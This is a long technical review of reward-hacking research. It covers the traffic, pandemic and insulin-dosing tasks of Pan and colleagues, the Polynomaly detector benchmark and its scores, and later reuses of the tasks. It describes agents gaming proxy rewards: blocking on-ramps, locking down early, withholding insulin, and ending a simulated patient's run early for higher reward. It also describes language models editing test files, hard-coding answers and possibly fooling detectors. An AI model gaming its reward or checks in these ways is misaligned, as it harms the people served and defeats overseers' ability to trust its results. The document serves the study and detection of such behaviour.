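Fox and colleagues' results are consistent with the variant's reward. They compared their agent with a standard controller that also received no meal announcements. The agent's median risk was 6.5, compared with 8.9 for the controller. The agent's patients spent less time with low glucose (0.7% against 2.0%) but slightly more time with high glucose (26.2% against 24.7%). This was a good trade under the reward because one reading of 50 adds as much risk as 16 readings of 180.

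### A reward that favoured an early death

Fox and colleagues noticed that the risk function alone could reward an agent for killing the patient. The simulation stops when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. Because every reward is zero or negative, the agent can get a higher total reward by ending the run early.

Suppose an agent keeps the average risk at 6.5 for ten days. With 288 readings a day, its total undiscounted reward is −18,720. If it instead gave a huge dose and glucose fell below 10 within an hour, this total would be no worse than about −4,800, even if the risk stayed at its worst permitted value for the whole hour. Fox and colleagues therefore subtract 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose leaves the range. In a test on six patients, this penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%.

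They also tried rewarding time spent in the normal range and closeness to a target level, but the risk function led to fewer episodes of low blood sugar. They warned that an agent might use too much insulin, since the reward doesn't depend on how much it uses, and suggested that later researchers could take resources into account, as Pan and colleagues' true reward does.

### The break-even between insulin and emergencies

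Pan and colleagues define the true reward as the expected cost of the treatment plan, which is the cost of insulin plus the expected cost of hospital visits. They use published average prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low glucose. If a patient uses u units a day and has a probability q of needing a visit on any day, the expected daily cost is

0.32u + 1,350q

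One visit costs as much as 1,350 / 0.32 = 4,219 units of insulin. A treatment that uses more insulin saves money only if it averts visits often enough:

| Extra insulin per day | Extra cost per day | Must avert one visit at least every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $0.32 | 4,219 days (11.6 years) |
| 5 units | $1.60 | 844 days (2.3 years) |
| 10 units | $3.20 | 422 days (1.2 years) |
| 20 units | $6.40 | 211 days (7 months) |

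Pan and colleagues report that the larger networks' treatment fell on the expensive side of this line. They do not give the extra dose or the number of visits averted, so we cannot tell how far over it was. Ten units would be a large change for some of the virtual patients, who need between about 16 and 68 units a day. Children need the least.

The answer also depends on who pays. If insurance reduced the price of insulin to $0.10 a unit while a visit still cost $1,350, ten extra units a day would pay for themselves if they averted one visit every 1,350 days. If insurance covered the visits but not the insulin, the patient would save money by using as little insulin as possible. Whether the same doses and glucose levels count as reward hacking or good treatment could therefore depend on the patient's insurance.

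Rare emergencies are also hard to count. Fox and colleagues tested each trained network on 1,000 simulated days per patient. If visits occurred once every 422 days, such a test would contain 2.4 visits on average, and about one test in 11 would contain none. Fox and colleagues had the same problem counting catastrophic failures. One of their methods had 20 failures in 9,000 ten-day runs but none in the first part of the data, which covered more than 12 years. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they estimated the number of visits. They may have calculated it from the risk measure. That would avoid the noise, but the result would depend on how well the measure predicts visits.

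Cost rose as the networks grew, but behaviour did not change suddenly. This may be because an agent can give slightly more insulin and get a slightly lower risk, whereas the car on the ramp either merges or stays put.

### How more insulin could mean less risk

It seems odd that giving more insulin reduced risk, since insulin causes low glucose. Pan and colleagues say their measure reflects the likelihood of an acute episode of low glucose, and that the larger networks reduced this risk. But the measure also penalises high glucose, so there are two possible explanations.

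The larger networks may have timed their doses better. Fox and colleagues' agent gave most of its insulin for a meal within an hour of the patient eating, while the standard controller took more than 90 minutes. Late insulin can still be acting after the meal's glucose has gone, which makes the patient's glucose drop too far. An agent with good timing can give more insulin in total and still cause fewer lows.

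The extra insulin may instead have mainly reduced high glucose. Risk would then fall, but emergency visits for low glucose would not, so no savings would offset the cost of the insulin. This would help explain why the treatment cost more. It would also mean that the true reward left out the main benefit, because it puts no price on the damage from high glucose that appears years later. Pan and colleagues do not report how long their patients spent at high and low glucose levels, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

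### The cheapest treatment

The cost reward has a more serious problem if the two published prices make up all of it. This invented example compares three ways of treating an adult:

| Treatment | Insulin | Visits for low glucose | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 units | One every 500 days | $16.00 + $2.70 = $18.70 |
| More insulin, well timed | 60 units | None | $19.20 |
| No insulin | 0 units | None | $0 |

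The second treatment eliminates every emergency but costs more than the first. The third, which gives no insulin, is the cheapest because the patient never has an emergency caused by an insulin overdose, though in reality the patient would die.

Also charging $1,350 for emergency room visits caused by high glucose would help, but perhaps not enough, because the untreated patient would have to make more than one visit every 72 days before ordinary treatment became cheaper. The reward needs a price for death or lasting harm. At the $11.6 million per statistical life that Knox and colleagues cited, ten extra units of insulin a day, which cost $1,168 a year, would be worth buying if they reduced the patient's yearly risk of death by only one in 10,000.

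Pan and colleagues trained agents on health risk and judged them by cost, but did not train an agent to minimise cost. Their example shows that cost, which they treat as the true reward, would be dangerous to optimise and cannot capture everything the patient wants. It does not show that any of the treatments they compared was bad, since all of them gave the patient insulin.

### Whose objective it is

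Pan and colleagues defend the cost objective on behalf of poorer patients and cite research on Americans who use less insulin than they need because of its price. Cost can also affect health, since patients whose pumps use insulin faster than they can afford may start to ration it. The simulator cannot represent this rationing.

Most patients who can afford insulin would probably say that they take it to stay healthy and want to pay a reasonable price. For them, health risk is closer to the true aim, and cost is a consideration to weigh against it. Health and cost are not two measures of the same concept, so the proxy does not fit Pan and colleagues' label of ontological misspecification. If the true reward combined them, the proxy would leave out cost, as the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost. Laidlaw and colleagues made health risk the true reward in their later version of the task.

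Another approach is to base the reward on the patient's preferences. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) introduces PAINT, which learns a dosing policy from patients' records. A sketching tool adds a continuous reward to the past data to reflect the outcomes the patient wants, and the agent learns from that reward. Two patients with the same condition could then have different policies. PAINT would still need some fixed limits, since a patient's preferences might lead to unsafe doses.

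Researchers can also keep safety out of the sum and treat it as a constraint. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes as its testbed, describes the usual approach, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Applied to Pan and colleagues' pair, the agent would look for the cheapest treatment whose average risk stayed below, say, 7. That would rule out withholding insulin, because an untreated patient's glucose would settle far above the normal range. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing the constraints. Here someone would still have to choose the 7, and a patient who struggles to pay for insulin might accept a higher number than a doctor would.

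## What more capable agents did across the suite, and attempts to detect it (2022)

Agents with larger networks blocked on-ramps, imposed early lockdowns and chose costlier insulin treatment. Pan and colleagues treat network size as one source of "optimization power", by which they mean how wide a range of policies an agent can effectively search. Longer training, more precise actions and better observations should widen that range too, so they varied each of these on one task as a check. They also measured how closely the proxy rewards tracked the true rewards, and challenged other researchers to detect bad policies without looking at the true reward.

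### Four ways to make an agent more capable

| What changed | Task and proxy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | All nine pairs | Generally rose | Fell in five pairs |
| More training steps | *Riverraid*, too little weight on smooth movement | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More precise actions | Traffic, velocity in place of commute time | Stayed about the same | Fell |
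| More testing for infection | Pandemic, no political cost | No clear change | Fell slightly |

The experiment on network size is the broadest, but true reward fell in only five of its nine pairs. Pan and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that more capable agents "typically" exploit a flawed reward better, and in another that they "often" do, which fits this result better.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network does not always make an agent more capable. The proxy reward is a partial check on capability, because an agent that earns more of it is better at what it was trained to do. But the actor and critic networks always grew together, so the results cannot show whether the harm came from a policy that could represent more complicated behaviour or from better estimates of future reward during training.

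Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε, while keeping the network size fixed. If the agent chooses 0.37 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² when ε is 0.5, and at 0.4 m/s² when ε is 0.1. They compare finer precision to a car correcting its course every millisecond instead of every second, although the experiment changed how finely the agent could set its acceleration, not how often.

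The traffic and pandemic checks are weaker evidence than they seem. With finer control or more test results, the agents lost true reward but gained no proxy reward, so these cases don't clearly fit the definition of reward hacking. Perhaps many policies earn about the same proxy reward, and with the extra control or information, training happened to settle on one with a lower true reward. A designer should still worry about this, since they would see nothing wrong in the training logs, but it is not evidence that the agents got better at exploiting the proxy.

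Both checks also used proxies under which larger networks had already sharply lowered the true reward. They show that the true reward can fall in more than one way under a bad proxy, but they provide little evidence about whether capability does harm under proxies in general. Of the three checks, only the *Riverraid* check found that the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell.

### Sudden drops and how much warning they give

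In the suite's four phase transitions, the proxy reward rose rapidly at the network size where the true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues say the agents' behaviour typically changed at the same point, and they describe the change in two of the four cases, the blocked on-ramp and the early lockdown.

Tests on small agents would reveal a steady decline in true reward but give little warning of a sudden one. Pan and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely on extrapolating trends from smaller systems, and also need ways to examine what a network has learned before a new behaviour takes over.

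How sudden a drop looks depends partly on which network sizes the researchers tested. If one network has several times as many parameters as the next smaller one, a gradual decline between the two sizes would look like a jump. The descriptions of behaviour give some evidence of a sharp change in the traffic task, because a car stopping for good is different in kind from a car merging, regardless of which sizes were tested. The case for a sharp change is weaker in the pandemic task, where an agent could tighten restrictions a day earlier, then two days earlier, and so on.

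*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, with a scale threshold for reward hacking in one coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that, when questioned directly, also showed a measurable understanding of how the automatic evaluator worked and how to exploit it. This is more hopeful than the 2022 result because a developer might be able to look for this understanding in advance. However, the study found more of it in instruction-tuned models than in their base models (0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3). It also suggests that safety training can partly keep this understanding from showing up as hacking, so a model may know how to exploit the evaluator without visibly doing so.

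*SimHack* (2026) uses patterns learned from reference runs to predict, before a training run, when detectable reward hacking will begin. Its predictions captured how the onset shifted when the researchers changed the model size, the number of rollouts, the learning rate or the order of the prompts. They recommend the method mainly for comparing the risk of different training plans, because it does not reproduce every detail of a full run. It probably offers less protection against a kind of hacking that is absent from the reference runs, as ramp blocking would have been when a traffic agent first did it.

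### Proxies that usually agreed with the true reward

One possible explanation for all these failures is that the proxies were simply bad, with little relation to the true rewards. To test this, Pan and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the two:

ρ = cov(P, T) / (σ_P · σ_T)

Here P and T are the proxy and true rewards of a run, cov(P, T) measures how much they vary together, and σ_P and σ_T are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the rewards plotted against each other fall on a rising straight line, −1 if they fall on a descending one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

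For a given network size, they took two saved copies of the agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it earned the most proxy reward. They ran each copy 30 times and calculated the correlation across those runs. Of the four cases they tested, the correlation was negative only for the merge task with velocity in place of commute time. It was positive in the other three, including cases where the agent hacked its reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agent than for the early one, but still high.

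Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, because the correlation is measured across runs of one policy, while training chooses between different policies. The invented figures below show how this can happen in the pandemic task. A government that acts late loses no points for political cost, while one that acts early loses 5 points in every run.

| Outbreak | Late policy, proxy | Late policy, true | Early policy, proxy | Early policy, true |
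|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | −6 | −6 | −3 | −8 |
| Moderate | −5 | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Mild | −4 | −4 | −1 | −6 |

Milder outbreaks improve both rewards equally, so the correlation between them is exactly 1 within each policy. The proxy would have looked perfect to a designer who had watched only the late policy. But switching from the late policy to the early one raises the proxy reward by 3 points and lowers the true reward by 2, and the correlation over all six runs is about −0.4.

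The measured correlations were consistent with the amount of hacking. Pan and colleagues saw no hacking in a highly correlated pair of proxy and true rewards, and the most hacking in the negatively correlated pair. Four cases are not enough to establish a rule, and 30 runs leave a wide margin of error. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with an underlying value from about 0.2 to 0.7, and one of 0.2 could come from an underlying value below zero. Laidlaw and colleagues later defined reward hacking using the correlation under a base policy.

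### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Calculating this correlation requires the true reward, which a traffic authority or health ministry may rarely observe. Pan and colleagues therefore created Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector must classify a policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The detector can use a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible.

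The benchmark contains 74 traffic and pandemic policies with networks of various sizes, divided among five tasks. One researcher compared the policies' average true rewards and labeled 38 of them problematic. The trusted policies have small or medium-sized networks, because those usually earned a reasonable true reward without hacking.

Pan and colleagues also provided some simple detectors, which measure how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. They work as follows:

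1. Run the unknown policy five times in traffic or 32 times in the pandemic task.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic task, record how likely the unknown policy is to take each action.
3. Work out how likely the trusted policy would be to take each action in that same state.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances from all the runs into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range.

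The detectors use two measures of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p · ln(p/m)

The Hellinger distance, in its usual form, is √(1 − Σ√(p·q)). Both are zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose that on one day of an epidemic the trusted policy has an 80% chance of keeping the current restrictions and a 10% chance each of tightening and relaxing them. The unknown policy has an 80% chance of tightening them and a 10% chance each of keeping and relaxing them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.58, out of a maximum of 1.

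The range of the Hellinger distance helps detect short departures from the trusted policy, while the mean helps detect lasting ones. If the policies differ by 0.58 on ten days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the mean is only about 0.03, but the range is 0.58. If they differ by 0.1 every day, the mean is 0.1 and the range is zero.

### The detectors' scores

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

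| Task | Problematic policies | Hidden layers of trusted policy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 96, 96 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, velocity near the merge | 9 of 16 | 16, 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, velocity | 7 of 23 | 4 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 64, 64 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
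| Pandemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 16, 16 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the pandemic task, the detectors' scores ran from slightly worse than chance to 88%. The range-based detector may have done best there because the early lockdown departed only briefly from what the trusted policy would have done.

These percentages come from very few comparisons. Six problematic and seven acceptable pandemic policies make 42 pairs, and the three detectors ranked 19, 25 and 37 of them correctly. A detector that assigned scores at random would rank at least 37 correctly about once in 90 attempts, so the best result is probably more than luck, though the evidence is weaker because it is one of the three highest of 15 scores. Random scoring could easily produce the other two pandemic results.

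Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags):

F-1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They give the highest F-1 that each detector could reach at any threshold. In the first row of the table it is 0.824 for all three detectors, which looks good. But flagging all ten policies would give a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, and therefore the same F-1:

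2 · 0.7 · 1 / 1.7 = 0.824

The same is true of the range detector in the second row (0.720) and the fourth (0.857). Five of the 15 F-1 scores are thus no better than those from flagging everything. The pandemic result is stronger, with 0.923 for the range detector against 0.632 for flagging everything. In practice, a user would also have to choose the detector's threshold without knowing the labels.

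### Why distance from a trusted policy is a poor guide

The mean distances did little better than chance on the merge task with the velocity proxy. That proxy led policies to block the on-ramp, which a person watching the road would notice quickly. One problem is that a policy can differ from the trusted one for harmless reasons. The trusted policy here had only four hidden units, and the 16 acceptable policies may have driven quite differently from it without driving badly. A policy that was much better than the trusted one would also get a high anomaly score.

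The distance also depends on how random each policy is. Agents trained with PPO usually draw accelerations from a bell curve. If two bell curves both have a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and their averages differ by 1 m/s², the Hellinger distance between them is 0.34. If their averages are equal but their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2 m/s², the distance is 0.62. A policy with the same average acceleration as the trusted one but less variation can therefore look more suspicious than one with a different average.

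Small differences in action can also have large effects, which a detector that only compares actions may miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes a similar criticism of the usual safeguard for language models, which measures the KL divergence between the model in training and an earlier version. KL divergence adds up differences in the probability of each word or word fragment, regardless of which ones matter. A model can therefore adopt a flattering tone, for example, while diverging very little.

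Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually include a detector in training, so that agents learn to avoid behaviour it flags. They warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector, which would have to withstand attempts to fool it. Their baseline tests did not cover this.

### Problematic policies under a proxy that did no harm

The labels are another weakness of the benchmark. In the misweighted merge task, 7 of the 10 policies are labelled problematic, but the proxy is probably the one that underweights acceleration, and true reward under that proxy did not fall as networks grew. Plots from Pan and colleagues' correlation study support this identification. The pair labelled "accel" was highly correlated and showed no hacking, while the pair labelled "bottle", presumably for the bottleneck, was positively correlated and did show hacking. The file names suggest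 but do not prove which proxy went with which road.

If the identification is right, most of the seven policies were probably labelled problematic for reasons other than reward hacking. The labels are relative, so the lowest-scoring policies in a group can count as problematic even if the proxy is harmless. Training could also have gone badly in some runs, and a policy that drives poorly gets a low true reward too. Only 7 of the 23 policies trained on the velocity proxy are problematic, although that proxy produced the clearest reward hacking in the suite. A detector with an AUROC of 81% on the first group may therefore be detecting poor driving in general.

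A second labeller could have shown how much the results depend on one person's judgement. Having someone watch the runs and record what went wrong would have been even more useful, because a car that does not merge and a car that merges badly would then have had different labels.

### Later research on detection

Researchers have reused the suite's simulators much more than its detection task, which seems to have attracted little or no follow-up in 2025 and 2026. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both use tasks from the suite to study how to prevent reward hacking during training.

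The closest later study of detection in conventional reinforcement learning, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), tested six detectors in other environments: Atari games, simulated robots, gridworlds and three tasks built to elicit hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 runs and agreed closely (kappa 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement). The combined detectors had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. However, Shihab and colleagues in one place describe all 2,156 runs as free of hacking, which cannot be right if they measured recall on those runs.

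Two of their detectors also need the true reward, so they would not solve the problem Polynomaly poses. One raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5 from its expected level. It might have missed some of the hacking in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation often stayed high after training.

Most recent detection research deals with language models that write code, whose cheating is easier to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming problems in an environment where they could hard-code the answers to tests or edit the test files, and compared three detection methods with human review. A language model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan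 and Qian, 2026) assembled 517 human-checked runs covering 54 categories of exploit, compared with the 74 policies in Polynomaly.

*RH-Detect* (2026) still uses AUROC, but its detectors are language models that read a transcript of an assistant's work and estimate the probability that the user would want it flagged as a possible reward hack. Unlike the 2022 detectors, they need no trusted policy, but they do need a record that shows what went wrong. A transcript shows when an assistant has edited a test file, but to judge a list of accelerations or insulin doses, a model would also have to know how traffic or the patient's body responds.

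## How the tasks changed when others reused them (2024–2026)

Since 2024, researchers have used the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks to test remedies for reward hacking, usually crediting the tasks to Pan and colleagues. But they have changed the rewards, how training starts and how they report scores, so two papers that use the same task name may describe different experiments. The largest change is in the glucose task, where the true reward and the proxy have switched roles.

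Laidlaw and colleagues made most of the changes in 2024. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds on their code, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tests an alternative to their method on the same tasks. Two papers from 2026 use the simulators to study language models. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had a language model write policies. In the other, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used one to help write rewards.

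### The rewards in each version

| Paper | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | True: commute time and acceleration. Four proxies | True: economic, health and political costs. Two proxies | True: cost of treatment. Proxy: health risk |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | True: commute time. Proxy: average velocity | Proxy omits political cost | True: health risk. Proxy: cost of insulin |
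| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | Same | Same | True: health risk. Proxy: cost of insulin and hospital visits |
| *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* | Velocity replaces commute time; both rewards include acceleration and headway | Same | True: health risk. Proxy: expected patient cost |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | One given reward | One given reward | One given reward |
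| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | True reward and learned rewards | True reward and learned rewards | True reward and learned rewards |

The reused set of tasks has one proxy per task, down from nine proxies in total, and omits *Riverraid*. Laidlaw and colleagues added the tomato-watering grid and a chatbot task, in which a small model's ratings of answers are the proxy reward and a larger model's ratings are the true reward.

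The three remaining tasks come from the five pairs in which true reward fell in 2022. None of the four pairs in which it did not fall remain. This makes sense for testing a remedy, which has nothing to prevent if the agent already behaves well. But a remedy can also hold back an agent whose proxy is harmless, and the remaining tasks cannot be used to measure by how much.

Cutting the original nine pairs to three also removed two kinds of error, misweighting and scope misspecification, because Pan and colleagues had labelled all three surviving proxies ontological. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes its tasks as covering all three kinds, but only the original nine pairs did. Nobody using the later versions has tested a remedy on the proxy that measured velocity only near the merge.

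### Printed weights and a longer lockdown

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* prints the weights, which the 2022 paper described only in words. In traffic, commute time and acceleration each have a weight of 1, and headway (the gap to the car in front) has 0.1. The pandemic weights are:

| Term | True reward | Proxy | Original reward by Kompella and colleagues |
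|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 | 10 | None |
| Patients beyond hospital capacity | None | None | 0.4 |
| Political cost | 10 | 0 | None |
| Severity of restrictions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes in restrictions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The weights alone do not show how much each term matters, because the terms may have different units. Suppose infections are measured as a share of the population and the severity of restrictions runs from 0 to 1. The strictest lockdown would then lower the proxy reward by 0.1 a day, as much as infections in another 1% of the population. In a town of 1,000, the agent would gain by keeping everything closed if this meant more than ten fewer infected people. If political cost also ran from 0 to 1, a day of maximum political cost would lower the true reward 100 times as much as a day of the strictest lockdown does through the restrictions term.

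Weights like these could explain why the papers describe the pandemic agent's behaviour differently. Pan and colleagues reported an agent that restricted early and then kept restrictions low on average. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that the agent trained on the proxy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. The objections to the 2022 result apply less strongly to this later version, because a long lockdown with little infection is easier to call a failure than a short early one.

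### Health risk and cost change places

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained the glucose agent on health risk and judged it by the cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two, training on cost and judging by health risk. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls the true reward "magni_bg", evidently after Magni and colleagues, whose risk function Fox and colleagues had used to train their insulin agent.

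Swapping the rewards also reverses the hack:

| | 2022 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trains on | Low health risk | Low cost |
| Change in treatment | More insulin | Less insulin |
| Harm under the true reward | Higher bills | Unhealthy glucose levels |

The new agent saves money with every unit of insulin it withholds. The patient's glucose then rises, but a proxy based only on the price of insulin does not include this. Adding hospital visits to the proxy might not help, because the 2022 cost formula counted only visits for low glucose, and withholding insulin reduces those too.

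Laidlaw and colleagues' scores show how severe the result is. Their base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and the agent trained on cost without any remedy had −599,000. An agent trained directly on health risk had −43,400. If these are totals over full episodes of 5,760 readings, the average risk per reading was:

- 72,600 / 5,760 = 12.6 for the base policy
- 599,000 / 5,760 = 104 for the agent trained on cost
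- 43,400 / 5,760 = 7.5 for the agent trained on health risk

The last figure is close to the median risk of 6.5 that Fox and colleagues reported for their agent, which supports this reading of the totals. Under the Magni risk function, a patient whose glucose stayed at about 590 mg/dL (the upper limit of normal is 180) would have a risk of 104.

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, and they found that cost met this requirement as a proxy for health. This is probably because the base policy gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the expensive moments are also the risky ones. But the insulin is a response to the risk, so an agent that cuts the dose to save money leaves high glucose untreated.

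Laidlaw and colleagues present the task as one that Pan and colleagues had studied, and they don't mention the swap. The swap was probably deliberate, since Pan and colleagues thanked Cassidy Laidlaw in their 2022 paper for comments on the writing. The summary table in that paper already listed low health risk as the task's aim.

With the new pair of rewards, there is little dispute that the agent did something wrong, because almost nobody would accept dangerous glucose levels in return for a smaller insulin bill. The proxy is less believable, though, as an honest attempt to specify what a designer wants. Fox and colleagues trained an insulin agent on health risk, but it is hard to imagine an engineer programming a pump only to save money.

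### Base policies copied from existing controllers

Pan and colleagues used trusted policies to detect bad behaviour, but not to train agents. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a base policy for each task because they define reward hacking by comparison with one, and their remedy keeps the agent close to it. For the three practical tasks, they used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to choose the actions that existing controllers were recorded taking in the same situations. They could have used the driver model directly in the traffic task, but they imitated it because base policies are often learned this way in practice.

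The traffic policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, so the automated cars drive much like the simulated human drivers around them. The pandemic policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.

The glucose policy imitates a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard device in engineering. In its basic form, it sets the dose by

dose = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

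where e is the gap between the patient's glucose and the target. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set the strength of each response.

For the tomato grid, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

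*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses weaker base policies because it studies what to do when no good policy is available. The traffic and glucose policies imitate only a few demonstrations, and the tomato-grid policy comes from a layout with only some of the tomatoes.

The quality of the base policy affects what counts as reward hacking under the 2024 definition. Suppose a trained glucose agent scores −100,000. It would be hacking its reward when compared with Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy, which scores −72,600, but would be an improvement over a weaker base policy that scores −150,000.

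### Settings that make hacking happen

The table compares the original training setup with the one Laidlaw and colleagues introduced. The later episode lengths come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which keeps their configurations for these three tasks.

| Setting | 2022 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO; SAC for glucose | PPO |
| Network size | Varied | Fixed for each task |
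| Starting policy | Random weights | Base policy |
| Traffic episode | 270 steps | 300 steps |
| Pandemic episode | 200 steps | 192 steps |
| Glucose episode | Not given | 5,760 steps (20 days) |

Pan and colleagues had mostly kept the training settings from the original code. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted them, mainly so that the agent would optimise the proxy properly and would hack it if they applied no remedy. This was reasonable, since otherwise a remedy might seem to work only because training was too weak to produce the problem. But hacking in every later task is therefore a condition of the experiment, and does not show how often a proxy would fail under ordinary settings.

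Whether an agent hacks the proxy can depend on its starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains its tomato-grid agents from random weights because agents that started from the base policy did not hack the proxy. A decent starting policy may therefore give some protection on its own, at least on a small board where an agent can settle on watering tomatoes before it finds the sprinkler.

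The later papers also stopped varying network size, whose effect was the main question in 2022. Laidlaw and colleagues used two layers of 128 units for the pandemic and four layers of 512 for traffic. For glucose they used an LSTM (a network with a memory for sequences) with three layers of 64 units. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against the sudden changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues found in larger networks.

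### Smaller discrepancies and the public code

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill describe the glucose patients as having type 2 diabetes, although the simulator models type 1. People with type 2 usually still make some insulin, so the two conditions need different treatment. This is probably a mistake in the text, and it would not change the simulated patient. It could matter if the description given to the language model contained the same error, because the model uses information about the disease from its training.

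They also say that their comparison PPO agents used Laidlaw and colleagues' implementation and settings but started from random weights. Laidlaw and colleagues started from the base policy and tuned their settings for that starting point, so PPO scores in the two papers may differ even if the rewards are the same.

Other discrepancies concern credit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* lists the tomato grid among the tasks that Pan and colleagues used, but Pan and colleagues only cited it as earlier work by Leike and colleagues. The paper also credits the tuning of the insulin controller to a 1999 introduction to PID control, while Laidlaw and colleagues credit the simulator's designers and cite a 2013 paper.

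All six papers announce public code or data. Pan and colleagues released the data for their detection benchmark, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill released the task descriptions they gave the language model, along with examples of the policies it wrote. Given the shared code, Laidlaw and colleagues probably use the same glucose proxy as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. One paper describes the proxy as the cost of insulin and the other adds hospital visits, but the agent learns from the reward function in the code.

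Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill note that most of their environments are publicly available and probably in the training data of the language model used as the agent. A good score may therefore partly reflect what the training data contained about the task.

### Which scores can be compared

The 2022 scores are not directly comparable with later ones because the glucose scores measure opposite things and the traffic and pandemic episodes have different lengths. A longer traffic episode lowers the true reward of an agent that blocks the on-ramp, because the stranded passengers wait longer.

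The most comparable results are the unscaled true rewards that Laidlaw and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* report for the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. But Laidlaw and colleagues report the median of five training runs, while the other paper reports the mean of three. A single very bad run can pull the mean far below the median. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic results has a median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600, so its mean could be far lower.

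The main results in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* use a different scale:

score = (J − J_base) / (J_true − J_base)

J is the true reward of the agent being tested, J_base that of the base policy, and J_true that of an agent trained on the true reward. The base policy scores 0 and the agent trained on the true reward scores 1. With Laidlaw and colleagues' figures for these two policies, a glucose agent with a true reward of −50,000 would score 0.77. With a weaker base policy at −150,000, it would score 0.94, even though the patient's treatment is the same. The paper also cuts scores off at −1, which hides the size of the worst failures. Without the cutoff, Laidlaw and colleagues' agent trained on cost would score about −18.

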